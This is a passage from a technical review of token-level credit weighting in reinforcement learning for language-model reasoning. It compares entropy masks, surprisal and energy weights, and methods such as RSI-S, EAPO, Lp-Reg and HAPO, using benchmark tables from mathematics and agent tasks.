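| 0.99 and 0.01 | Drops both | Drops both |

In the middle row, the filter depends on which token the model draws, so the updates from tokens that make no difference to the answer no longer cancel. If the model draws "So" with probability 0.9 and "Wait" with probability 0.1, and the advantage is +1 either way, the filter keeps the updates from "So" and drops those from "Wait", which makes the expected update to "Wait" −0.09. RSI-S can therefore favour the usual wording in successful traces, even if both words are equally useful.

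On six AIME and AMC contests, RSI-S improved on GRPO at all three model sizes, while the entropy mask did so at only one:

| Model | GRPO | Top 20% by entropy | RSI-S | Answer length, GRPO | Answer length, top 20% | Answer length, RSI-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 14.25 | 1,109 | 1,066 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 21.83 | 1,205 | 1,120 | 1,022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 31.24 | 1,167 | 1,157 | 901 |

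The gains of 2.10, 3.30 and 2.19 points depend on the choice of bound. Lv and colleagues tested three upper bounds for each model, and their main results use the one that gave the best score on these same contests. With a bound of 0.9 for every model, the gains would be 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08.

Both bounds seem to matter. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 21.83% to 19.14% without the upper bound, and to 18.45% without the lower one, slightly below GRPO. Filters with fixed probability limits, such as 0.1 to 0.9, did worse than GRPO at every model size.

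Li and colleagues also looked at the entropy of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and its entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the weight and high when the weight is spread over many. Attention entropy was only weakly correlated with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19 across 97,995 tokens). "Wait" and "Maybe" were among the typical words where the next token was uncertain but attention was concentrated.

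Training only on the fifth of tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable, but averaged 31.72%, compared with 34.39% for training on all tokens. When training used the fifth with the most diffuse attention, five of the eight runs collapsed. The other three averaged 35.80% and scored 12.31% on AIME, compared with 5.83% for training on all tokens. But the average over all eight runs was 22.10%, so the three surviving runs overstate how well training on these tokens works.

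A gentler version kept every token but weighted each one between 0 and 1. The weights favoured tokens with concentrated attention early in training and tokens with diffuse attention later. This raised the average from 34.39% to 37.15%, and to 37.40% when Li and colleagues measured attention in an earlier layer. The opposite order reached 36.85%, although it did much worse on AIME. Since both orders helped almost equally on average, much of the gain probably doesn't depend on which tokens received credit first.

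### Longer answers

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the mask made answers 24% longer for the largest model, 61% longer for the middle one and 37% longer for the smallest. Accuracy didn't rise in proportion. The smallest model gained half a point with about 1,500 extra tokens per answer, while the largest gained 4 points with slightly fewer. Yeo and colleagues likewise found that entropy-based methods produced longer answers than GRPO.

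*Which Tokens Matter?* reports that answers became shorter instead, by 1% to 7% with the entropy mask and by 10% to 23% with RSI-S, which also improved accuracy. The experiments used older Qwen2.5 models with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and answers averaged little more than 1,000. Training on uncertain tokens therefore doesn't always lengthen answers, and a better filter doesn't need longer answers to improve accuracy.

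Length could still account for part of Wang and colleagues' gains, because they didn't compare masked and unmasked models at equal answer lengths. When they raised the limit for the masked 32-billion-parameter model from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54% to 68.12%, and its answers grew longer again. Yeo and colleagues tested the effect of length for their own method by making the other models continue their answers, but those models still did worse. Length alone thus doesn't produce better reasoning, but a model that has learned to use longer answers may benefit from a higher limit.

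### How much of the effect is due to uncertainty?

Uniform credit already concentrates learning on uncertain tokens, because confident ones have such small gradients. The entropy mask removes the little that confident tokens still contribute, which explains why dropping 80% of the tokens hurts performance so little and why the mask often has little benefit. In the one direct comparison with random tokens, on an 8-billion-parameter model, selecting by uncertainty scored about two thirds of a point higher, less than the variation between runs.

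Training on fewer tokens doesn't seem to help by itself, since training on a random fifth of tokens did slightly worse than training on all of them in both of Li and colleagues' setups. More stable training better explains the large off-policy gains. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a higher clipping limit gave the same improvement as the mask, and switching the 14-billion-parameter model to on-policy training improved GRPO by 6.30 points without restricting which tokens were trained.

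The effect of step size is less clear. Li and colleagues trained on their attention-based subsets with the loss divided by the number of either all tokens or only the selected ones, which changes the size of each update. Training on tokens with concentrated attention worked well either way. With diffuse-attention tokens, the model learned little when the loss was divided by all tokens, and training became unstable when it was divided by the selected ones. Changing the step size therefore changed how training on the diffuse-attention tokens failed, but didn't make it work.

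Wang and colleagues' gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters remain the strongest evidence that selecting uncertain tokens improves training. Huang and colleagues' on-policy gain of 2.17 points at 32 billion parameters partly supports them. Neither experiment included a comparison run trained on a random fifth of tokens. Even if the gains are real, they don't show whether the model learned from decisions or from wording, because the top fifth of tokens by entropy includes both and the mask trains them together.

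## What happens when credit is scaled by surprisal or by distance from the base model?

A surprisal weight, unlike an entropy mask, depends on which token the model draws, so by the neutral-token calculation it should favour rare wording whenever a solution is going well. Surprisal weights did worse than the alternatives in both tests on mathematics problems described below, and in one of them training broke down completely. Related weights have worked on other tasks, which gives some clues about when surprisal weighting fails.

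### A small correction to a frozen model

Lafuente-Mercado tested surprisal weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and learns a small correction to each of its large matrices. For a matrix W, the correction is BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 2,048 by 64 and A is 64 by 2,048, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers.

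Because a small correction barely changes surprisal, Lafuente-Mercado argues, the weights mostly copy the base model's and are nearly useless as a sign of what the model is learning. The difference between the two sets of weights has an upper limit:

Σₜ |wₜ − w⁰ₜ| ≤ 2δ / s̄⁰

Here w⁰ₜ is the weight that base surprisal would give, δ is the largest change in any token's log-probability, and s̄⁰ is the average base surprisal per token. (Lafuente-Mercado's published version divides by the total surprisal of the trace. That is too strict, because the changes also add up over all the tokens.)

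Suppose the average base surprisal is 0.3. If no log-probability has changed by more than 0.01, the sum is at most 0.067, so at most 3.3% of the credit has moved between tokens. If log-probabilities have changed by up to 0.3, the limit is 2, which is the largest value the sum could have anyway, so the formula is no longer useful. The argument therefore holds only if the correction is small, and low rank doesn't guarantee that, since a rank-1 matrix can contain large numbers.

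Credit weights can still be useful when they copy the base model's uncertainty. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both with LoRA and by updating all its parameters. Their entropy-based weights improved on GRPO by 6.5 points with LoRA and by 4.9 points without it, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, even though entropy under LoRA should copy the base model just as surprisal does. The copying isn't peculiar to LoRA, since Wang and colleagues found that the most uncertain positions changed little during a long DAPO run.

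### The test on Qwen3-1.7B

Lafuente-Mercado trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with GRPO and four solutions per problem. The LoRA correction had a rank of 64 and about 70 million adjustable numbers. Besides uniform credit and surprisal, the experiment included three other weights:

- Entropy reduction is the fall in entropy from one position to the next, or zero if entropy rises. A token gets a large weight if the model was uncertain before it and nearly certain after it.
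- Policy divergence is the size of the change in the token's log-probability since training began.
- ARCA, Lafuente-Mercado's own method, runs the model with and without the LoRA correction and measures how far apart the final internal states are at each token.

The table shows greedy accuracy on 200 test problems (accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token), the share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts, and the effective share of tokens that received credit. An effective share of 5% means the credit was as concentrated as if 5% of the tokens had split it equally.

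| Credit weight | Greedy accuracy | Right in four attempts | Effective share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.620 | 0.675 | 100% |
| Surprisal | 0.520 | 0.650 | 5.2% |
| Entropy reduction | 0.600 | 0.700 | 7.3% |
| Policy divergence | 0.565 | 0.670 | 5.5% |
| ARCA | 0.590 | 0.680 | 33.4% |

Greedy accuracy was 10 points lower with surprisal weights, a difference of 20 of the 200 problems. On a test this small, two equally good models would normally differ by about 5 points by chance. Average reward during training was also lower with surprisal weights, 0.326 compared with 0.362, so the gap is less likely to be just an accident of the test set. But each method was trained only once, for 100 updates, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The gap also shrinks to 2.5 points, or five problems, when the model has four attempts.

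Two other runs in the same experiment scored about as low without using surprisal. They used ARCA and reached 0.525 at rank 4 and 0.510 at rank 16. Their smaller corrections may have limited what the model could learn, though rank 16 did slightly worse than rank 4, which suggests some noise.

Concentrating credit on a few tokens probably doesn't explain surprisal's poor result by itself. Scaling by entropy reduction concentrated credit on almost as few tokens and scored within 2 points of uniform credit. Like surprisal, entropy reduction depends on the token drawn, but only through how certain the model is afterwards, so it doesn't favour a token just for being rare.

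The result for policy divergence is hard to interpret because the weights may have magnified tiny differences. Suppose the log-probabilities of four tokens change by 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.007. The last token gets 70% of the credit, although its probability has changed by less than 1%. To avoid dividing by zero, Lafuente-Mercado adds a small constant to every score before dividing it by the trace's total. If that constant were 0.1, the last token would get only 26%, close to the uniform share of 25%. How concentrated the credit is can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant.

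ARCA spread its credit more widely, as Lafuente-Mercado had predicted, but still scored 3 points below uniform credit. A large difference in internal state shows that training had an effect at a token, but not whether it changed the reasoning or the phrasing.

### A reward that fell to zero

Yeo and colleagues saw a much worse failure when they replaced entropy with the surprisal of the drawn token in one test on Qwen3-4B-Base. They kept their method's usual rule, which gives uncertain positions more weight in successes and less in failures. The reward began to fall after a few training steps and eventually reached zero, while the entropy version kept improving. They saw a similar collapse when they tried to reproduce A3PO, which also chooses tokens for extra credit by their probability.

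Surprisal may fail to distinguish rare choices from uncertain decisions, since even a confident model occasionally samples an improbable token. Some of these tokens are mistakes, and if the trace still reaches the right answer, weighting credit by surprisal reinforces the mistake more than the steps around it.

The neutral-token calculation points to a further problem. Yeo and colleagues' settings let the largest weight in a trace be four times the smallest. Take "So" with probability 0.9 and "Wait" with probability 0.1, and suppose that the choice makes no difference. The table leaves out the final rescaling of the weights within each trace:

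| Outcome | Weight on "So" | Weight on "Wait" | Expected push on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, advantage +1 | 1 | 4 | +0.27 |
| Failure, advantage −1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.07 |

The rare word gains in both successes and failures, so failures don't undo the effect of successes. Entropy weights would favour neither word. Luo and colleagues found that only doubling the credit of the most surprising tokens in successes made entropy grow out of control. Yeo and colleagues' variant allowed a stronger preference and added another in failures, so it may have driven the model towards random text.

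This would also explain why Lafuente-Mercado's run did not collapse, even though its credit was far more concentrated. That run used the same weights for successes and failures, so the bias towards rare words in successes partly cancelled the bias against them in failures. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments also differed in model size, learning rate and length of training.

### Advantage times surprisal

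*Delightful Policy Gradient* also treats successes and failures differently, with much better results. It multiplies each update by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−A · s))

where A is the advantage and s is the surprisal under the current policy. This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Common actions get a weight near 0.5 whatever the outcome. A rare action gets a weight near 1 if it succeeds and near 0 if it fails. The reasoning is that a rare success is a discovery worth repeating, while the policy already avoids a rare failure and gains little from avoiding it more.

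With an advantage of +1, "Wait" at a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91 and "So" gets 0.53. With an advantage of −1, the weights are 0.09 and 0.47. If choosing between the two tokens doesn't affect the reward, the expected push on "Wait" is +0.034 for either advantage. The bias is therefore in the same direction as in Yeo and colleagues' failed variant, but weaker.

One test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The model guessed the digit in each image and was told only whether the guess was right. On average over 100 seeds, the weighting closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradients and supervised training, in which the model sees the correct labels.

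Part of the benefit came from reducing the noise that rare wrong guesses add to the updates, and the rest came from shifting influence towards harder images. An ordinary policy gradient (without a baseline) learns from each image in proportion to p, the probability of guessing it correctly. If the model gets one image right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the easier one has nine times as much influence. The new weighting replaces p with p / (1 + p), which reduces the ratio to 5.2. Supervised training would give both images equal influence. GRPO already makes a similar correction by giving rare successes larger advantages, so a reasoning model trained with it might gain less from the new weighting.

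In another test, a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, had to write a sequence of symbols backwards. Averaged over 30 seeds, the weighting reduced errors more than PPO and two other methods. Its advantage grew as the sequences became longer and the symbols more varied. It was also competitive on 28 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run.

None of these tests involved natural language, and the paper leaves open whether the method works for training large language models. In the digit and reversal tasks, only one symbol is correct for each digit or place in the sequence. A rule that favours rare successes therefore can't favour a rare synonym in these tasks, though it can in a reasoning trace.

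### Base-model energy on an agent's actions

An agent, meaning a model that acts in an environment over several turns, writes two kinds of text. In the experiments of He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, the model first reasons between one pair of tags and then states its action between another. Before training, action tokens made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the text, so uniform credit went mostly to the reasoning. He, Zhu and colleagues' method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens a weight of 0.1 and action tokens a weight between 1 and 1.5. Within that range, an action token's weight depends on its energy:

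Eₜ = −log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The z values are the logits of the frozen model from before reinforcement learning. He and colleagues treat energy as a measure of uncertainty, but it differs from both entropy and surprisal. Logits of 2 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, about 88% and 12%, but the energy is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second. Like entropy, energy doesn't depend on which token the model draws.

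They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on four tasks: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; FrozenLake, a walk across slippery ice; small Sudokus; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With PPO, ActFocus had a higher final success rate than uniform credit in all eight combinations of task and model size, by 10.4 to 65.2 points. With GRPO, the final scores exaggerate the benefit, because the models trained with uniform credit often got worse late in training. These are the success rates for the larger model on each task:

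| Task | Final, uniform | Final, ActFocus | Best during training, uniform | Best during training, ActFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 23.2% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| FrozenLake | 12.5% | 6.8% | 26.2% | 19.1% |
| Sudoku | 15.8% | 79.5% | 70.9% | 80.9% |
| WebShop | 14.1% | 51.6% | 44.9% | 51.6% |

Comparing the best scores, ActFocus gained 5 to 10 points on three tasks and lost 7 on FrozenLake.

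How much of this is due to energy is less certain. On WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, uniform credit reached 22.7%. Reducing the weight of reasoning while treating all action tokens equally raised this to 29.7%, without using any measure of uncertainty. He and colleagues then tried four signals for varying the weights among action tokens:

| Signal | Model that supplies it | Success |
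|---|---|---|
| Energy | Frozen | 36.7% |
| Entropy | Frozen | 30.9% |
| Change in the token's log-probability | Both | 29.4% |
| Surprisal | Current policy | 26.2% |

Surprisal did worse than equal weights, but by only 9 of 256 shopping tasks. Energy did better than equal weights by 18 tasks, which is more convincing but could still be partly luck. He and colleagues also report conflicting figures for the energy setup, with a final score of 36.7% but a best score during training of 30.5%. If the lower figure is right, energy beat equal weights by less than a point. A stronger energy setting scored 39.8%, and a still stronger one scored 25.4%.

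The better-supported finding is that actions deserve more credit on these tasks than the reasoning before them. The tags identify the actions, so giving them more credit doesn't require the model's uncertainty. Actions such as "Up" or "Left" can be worded in few other ways, although WebShop's search queries can vary more.

### Credit where the model has already changed

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scaled each token's advantage by how far the trained model's predictions had moved from the base model's. Its analysis measures this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two models' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the mean of their probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and at most log 2, or about 0.69. For example, if "Wait" and "So" are the only possible tokens and training raises the probability of "Wait"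 from 0.1 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.15.

They chose this weight because training had changed the model's predictions at few positions. In traces from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, more than 83% of positions had almost no divergence from the base model. For a version trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative method, the figure was over 98%. Swapping tokens between the base and trained models suggested that the few changed positions mattered to accuracy.

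The weights could improve on the baselines, but Meng and colleagues caution that different models may need different choices for stable results. They present the method as a diagnostic experiment, not a finished training recipe.

Such weights also reinforce changes that training has already made. If a few lucky traces make "Wait" more common, the divergence at those positions rises, and later updates there get more weight. A position where the model hasn't yet learned a better choice gets little credit. The method may therefore work better after training has made some useful changes, which could be one reason it looked more promising here than in Lafuente-Mercado's 100-step run.

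Divergence doesn't simply follow uncertainty either. DAPO changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, whereas SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones. "The" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, but most of its occurrences had hardly changed, so a list of words can't replace measuring divergence at each position.

Meng and colleagues' analysis also gives a reason to doubt weights based on base surprisal. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Successful training thus mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. A weight proportional to base surprisal is largest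 for tokens with a base probability below 0.01, which training seldom promoted. Meng and colleagues add that the rare exceptions may still be important for reasoning.

### Improbable solutions as wholes

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) favour correct solutions whose overall probability is low. Every token within a solution still gets the same credit, so an improbable token gets no more than the others.

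This greatly weakens the bias towards rare wording, because a solution's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Writing "Wait" instead of "So" in the running example adds 2.2 to that sum. If the rest of the solution has a surprisal of 200, that raises the total by only about 1%.

Wording can still matter when it is unusual throughout a solution. Suppose one solution uses a method that the model chooses 5% of the time, which adds 3.0 to its surprisal, and is otherwise typical. Another uses the standard method, but its phrasing adds 0.1 at each of 100 tokens, or 10 in total. The second solution is less probable, even though the first uses the more unusual method. Longer solutions also tend to be less probable because they have more tokens.

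### What separates the successes from the failures

Lafuente-Mercado and He et al. give nearly opposite explanations for why surprisal fails. Lafuente-Mercado thinks it fails because it reflects the frozen base model rather than what training has changed. He et al. think it fails because it comes from the current policy and keeps changing, whereas a frozen model provides a stable signal. Neither explanation fits all the results. The entropy weights in Yeo et al. come from the changing policy and work well, while entropy from the frozen model added only about a point in the WebShop test.

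Whether the weight depends on the drawn token explains the results better. Surprisal depends on it, and weighting by surprisal did worse than the alternatives on mathematics and on WebShop. Entropy and energy don't depend on it, and neither favours a rare synonym over a common one. *Delightful Policy Gradient* is the exception, because its weights depend on the drawn action but still helped. Its tasks had few or no synonyms, so a rare success usually reflected a better choice. On this view, surprisal is a reasonable guide when different tokens mean different things, but a poor one when many of them are ways of saying the same thing.

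This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none varied only the amount of synonymy. None weighted tokens by base surprisal either. Lafuente-Mercado's run comes closest to doing so, since the policy probably stayed near the base model for its 100 updates. A longer run would be a harder test, because current and base surprisal would have more time to diverge.

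## Should an uncertain token be treated the same way in a success and in a failure?

Weighting credit by entropy avoids the bias towards rare wording, but the weight multiplies the advantage whether it is positive or negative. A rule that triples the credit of uncertain tokens in right answers also triples their blame in wrong ones, and researchers disagree about whether it should. An uncertain position in a failed trace may be where the model went wrong, or one of the few places where it could still have recovered.

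*ACPO* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the uncertain tokens in a failed trace are to blame for the failure. It pairs right and wrong traces for the same AIME problem and marks the first substantive error in each wrong one. The two traces have similar entropy before the error, but the wrong one has higher entropy after it. Many uncertain tokens in a failed trace therefore come after the mistake that caused the failure.

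### A second chance at the same point

Yeo and colleagues tested what happens when a model gets another try from confident and uncertain points. For each of two base models, they took 20 competition problems that the model had solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and picked two right and two wrong traces per problem. In the middle part of each trace, they chose two stretches of 32 tokens that were fairly close together, one with high average entropy and one with low. They then cut the trace just before each stretch and had the model write 64 new continuations. The table shows how often these reached the right answer:

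| Model | Original trace | Restart at a confident stretch | Restart at an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Right | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Yeo and colleagues call the first pattern "surprising success", because the model found the right answer through choices it might not repeat. They call the second "repeated failure", because the model tends to fail again when it restarts from a point where it was confident.

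Some of this pattern is expected, because a restart at a confident point mostly reproduces the original text. In the smaller model's correct traces, two continuations from a confident stretch matched for their first 29 tokens on average, compared with 4 from an uncertain stretch. A restart at an uncertain point is closer to a fresh attempt, so its success rate moves towards the model's usual rate on these problems, which was between 19% and 44%.

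The results also don't settle which tokens deserve the blame. In the smaller model's failed traces, the chance of success was 16.3% before the uncertain stretch and 7.0% before the confident one. Since these traces failed, they lost more of their chance from the uncertain point onwards than from the confident one. By the usual definition of advantage, that would justify *more* blame for what the model did at the uncertain point.

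The argument for penalizing confident tokens is that the model will otherwise keep making the same mistakes. In one of Yeo and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the minimum of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴ when xyz = 2. In 28 of 32 attempts, it used an inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and all 28 failed. It repeatedly treated x⁴y²z⁴ as (xyz)⁴. In the other four, it used Lagrange multipliers, and one succeeded.

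A further test showed that the model can recover even at confident points. Yeo and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step." at such points in newly sampled failed traces. Success rose from 15.9% to 25.8% for the smaller model and from 10.5% to 17.4% for the larger one. They didn't try a sentence unrelated to checking, so any interruption might have helped. The success rates without the added sentence were more than twice those in the first study (7.0% and 3.2%), although the method was the same. With only 40 failed traces per model, the exact figures depend on which traces were sampled.

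### More reward for uncertainty, more blame for confidence

Yeo and colleagues turned these observations into a training method, Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO). It first rescales each token's entropy to a number h between 0 and 1, with 0 at the batch's 10th percentile or below and 1 at its 90th percentile or above. The credit weight is then

wₜ = exp(κ · sign(A) · hₜ) / (average of exp(κ · sign(A) · h) over the trace)

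The constant κ is log 4, so no token in a trace can get more than four times the credit of another. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in every trace have h = 1 and the rest have h = 0. The weights are then:

| | Uncertain token | Confident token |
|---|---|---|
| Right trace | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong trace | 0.29 | 1.18 |

*ACPO* divides credit in the same directions. So does A3PO, the method in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but it selects tokens by their probability.

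The model can learn more at uncertain positions even when they receive lighter blame, because the expected push there depends on the gap between the weighted advantages of right and wrong traces. With advantages of +1 and −1, the gap is 2 under uniform credit, while EAPO raises it to 2.79 at uncertain positions and lowers it to 1.80 at confident ones.

The change also depends on how hard the problem is. The gap at uncertain positions nearly doubles, from 2.31 to 4.50, when one trace in four is right, but shrinks from 2.31 to 1.95 when three in four are right. Cheng and colleagues' capped entropy bonus has a similar effect, so some of EAPO's benefit may come from learning more from hard problems.

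Yeo and colleagues give another reason to reduce the penalty at uncertain positions. When training penalises a token, the probability it loses goes mainly to the alternatives that were already likely, so a large penalty can also narrow the model's remaining options. Suppose the model draws "Wait" with probability 0.4, and the alternatives are "So" at 0.4 and "Hmm" at 0.2. One penalty with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1 raises the share of "So" among the alternatives from 67% to 71%. A penalty a quarter as strong raises it only to 68%.

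The method improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for all four models:

| Model | GRPO | Best other method | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.5 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 73.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

EAPO's gain over GRPO is large for the base models and small for the two models that had already learned to reason. Over three training runs on the smallest base model, the 2024 AIME score averaged 20.2% with EAPO and 12.8% with GRPO, and each varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

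To find out which half of the rule helps, Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with all nine combinations of reward and blame:

| Extra reward in successes goes to | Extra blame on confident tokens | Uniform blame | Extra blame on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| No particular tokens | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

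Accuracy falls steadily from left to right and from top to bottom, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When uncertain tokens got extra reward, moving the extra blame from confident tokens to uncertain ones lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. The same change lowered it by 4.3 points on Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Different methods or different words

EAPO also made the base model's solutions more varied, including in their mathematical approach. Yeo and colleagues instructed one language model to summarise the approach in each response, ignoring notation and writing style. A second model grouped the summaries by strategy. The researchers then pooled the successful strategies from all the training methods and calculated what share each method found in 32 attempts per problem. EAPO found 62.2% and GRPO 51.6%.

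A method that solves more problems will recover more strategies, so they also compared equal numbers of right answers. On 27 problems, they collected 32 correct responses from each trained model. These contained an average of 2.42 strategies with EAPO and 1.74 with GRPO, compared with 1.86 for the model before training. The strategy labels aren't perfectly reliable. When a third language model repeated the grouping, its agreement with the first grouping was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

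EAPO mainly reduced how often the model returned to bad strategies. After EAPO, the model reused strategies from its earlier confident failures and got another wrong answer 23.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% after GRPO. It reused strategies from its uncertain successes 38.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 35.3% after GRPO.

EAPO's responses also contained more words such as "wait" per 1,000 tokens than those of any other method, on all four problem sets tested. Longer answers can't explain the higher rate, and the weighting doesn't favour a word just because it is rare. The words may have been useful where the model wrote them, or they may have spread with other changes in its behaviour.

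### Protecting improbable words in failed traces

Huang and colleagues also want to penalize some tokens less in failures, but they choose improbable words instead of uncertain positions. After ordinary GRPO training, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" remained mainly where the model was already confident. They argue that training penalizes these words too heavily where the model is less confident, because the words are far more common in failed traces. As a result, they think, "wait" becomes a fixed pattern and no longer opens a new line of reasoning.

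Their method, Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), adds a penalty at a position only if the drawn token meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest in the batch (the lowest 1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one).
- Its probability is more than 2% of the most likely token's probability, so it probably isn't noise.
- The trace has a negative advantage.

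At such a position, the method removes all tokens that fail the noise test and scales up the rest until their probabilities sum to 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this filtered distribution to the policy. It becomes large if the policy gives almost no probability to a token that passed the test.

A worked example suggests that the penalty gives an uncertain token little direct protection. Suppose "So" has probability 0.95, "Wait" has 0.02, and many stray tokens share the remaining 0.03. "Wait" just passes the noise threshold of 0.019, and filtering raises its probability to 0.0206. In on-policy training, an advantage of −1 pushes the logit of "Wait" down by 0.98, while the penalty pushes it up by only 0.0006. The penalty also pushes the stray tokens down by a total of 0.03, about 50 times as much, so its benefit may come largely from suppressing noise. In off-policy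 training, the filtered distribution stays fixed for several updates, so the protection grows if "Wait" loses probability in the meantime.

With on-policy training, Lp-Reg averaged higher than GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks, scoring 60.17% against 57.43% with the 14-billion-parameter model and 52.54% against 48.56% with the 32-billion-parameter model. It also beat GRPO with off-policy training, but at least one other method scored slightly higher than Lp-Reg at each size. Huang and colleagues continued one on-policy run of the larger model for 3,000 steps without a collapse.

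They then changed one part of the method at a time, using the smaller model:

- Without the noise filter, accuracy collapsed and entropy exploded.
- A fixed noise threshold of 0.02 worked less well than the relative one, but still clearly better than GRPO.
- Applying the penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy didn't help, and entropy collapsed after an initial rise.
- Applying it in successes as well as failures still beat GRPO, but the model learned more slowly.
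- Reversing the direction of the divergence made the results much worse, because the policy then had to imitate the filtered distribution closely.

Using a general entropy bonus instead lowered the on-policy score to 50.40% for the smaller model and 23.32% for the larger one. It also made stray words such as "cost" more common at low probabilities, but did little to restore improbable uses of "wait".

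Throughout training, models used "but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however" more often with Lp-Reg than with GRPO. In one published trace, the model writes "Wait" more than 20 times while working out how much of a repeatedly divided square is shaded. After boxing the right answer, it writes "Wait" again, re-solves the same equation and gives the same answer. So a model that uses exploratory words more often isn't always exploring more approaches.

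### The case for blaming uncertain tokens

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* starts from a different question: how much does the outcome reveal about the token that the model chose? By Bayes' rule,

P(token | outcome) / P(token) = P(outcome | token) / P(outcome)

If the model succeeds half the time from some position, but 80% of the time after a particular token, then learning that it succeeded makes that token 1.6 times as likely to have been chosen. The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information between token and reward. It can't exceed the entropy at that position, so when the entropy is 0.01, the outcome can provide almost no information about which token was chosen.

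Entropy is only an upper limit on how much information the outcome can carry about which token the model chose. Two equally likely synonyms have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but if they lead to success equally often, the outcome carries no information about which one the model chose.

To see which updates help, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on four kinds of tokens: uncertain and confident tokens in right traces, and uncertain and confident tokens in wrong ones. They counted a token as uncertain if its entropy was above the average for its group of traces, as it was for about a quarter of tokens. They ran each experiment twice, for 120 steps each time.

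In successes, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same AIME accuracy as training on uncertain ones. It also reduced the variety of solutions so much that, with 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved more. In failures, training on uncertain tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones and reached higher accuracy. The researchers conclude that penalizing uncertain tokens is useful because it can remove wrong branches. Penalizing confident tokens often discourages correct notation and routine phrases.

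Their method, Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), therefore strengthens both reward and blame at uncertain positions:

A′ = A + 0.2 · sign(A) · C

Here C is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy differs from the group average, limited to the range −|A|/2 to |A|/2. No token's credit can change by more than 10%, so the adjustment is much milder than EAPO's.

HAPO averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for DAPO. Switching off the adjustment for uncertain tokens in failures lowered HAPO's score to 47.2%, the largest drop from removing any one part. But a small change in the factor, from 0.2 to 0.3, lowered the score almost as much, to 47.3%, and a factor of 1 gave 47.6%.

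### Where the findings conflict

| Method | Uncertain tokens in successes | Uncertain or improbable tokens in failures | Confident tokens in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAPO | More reward | Less blame | More blame |
| Lp-Reg | No change | Some protection for improbable words | No change |
| HAPO | More reward | More blame | Less blame |

EAPO and HAPO both reward uncertain tokens more in successes, and their experiments support this. EAPO and Lp-Reg both try to limit the damage from blaming tokens in failures, but they select different tokens. Neither method worked with the other's way of selecting tokens. Lp-Reg failed when it used high-entropy tokens, and EAPO collapsed when it used surprisal instead of entropy.

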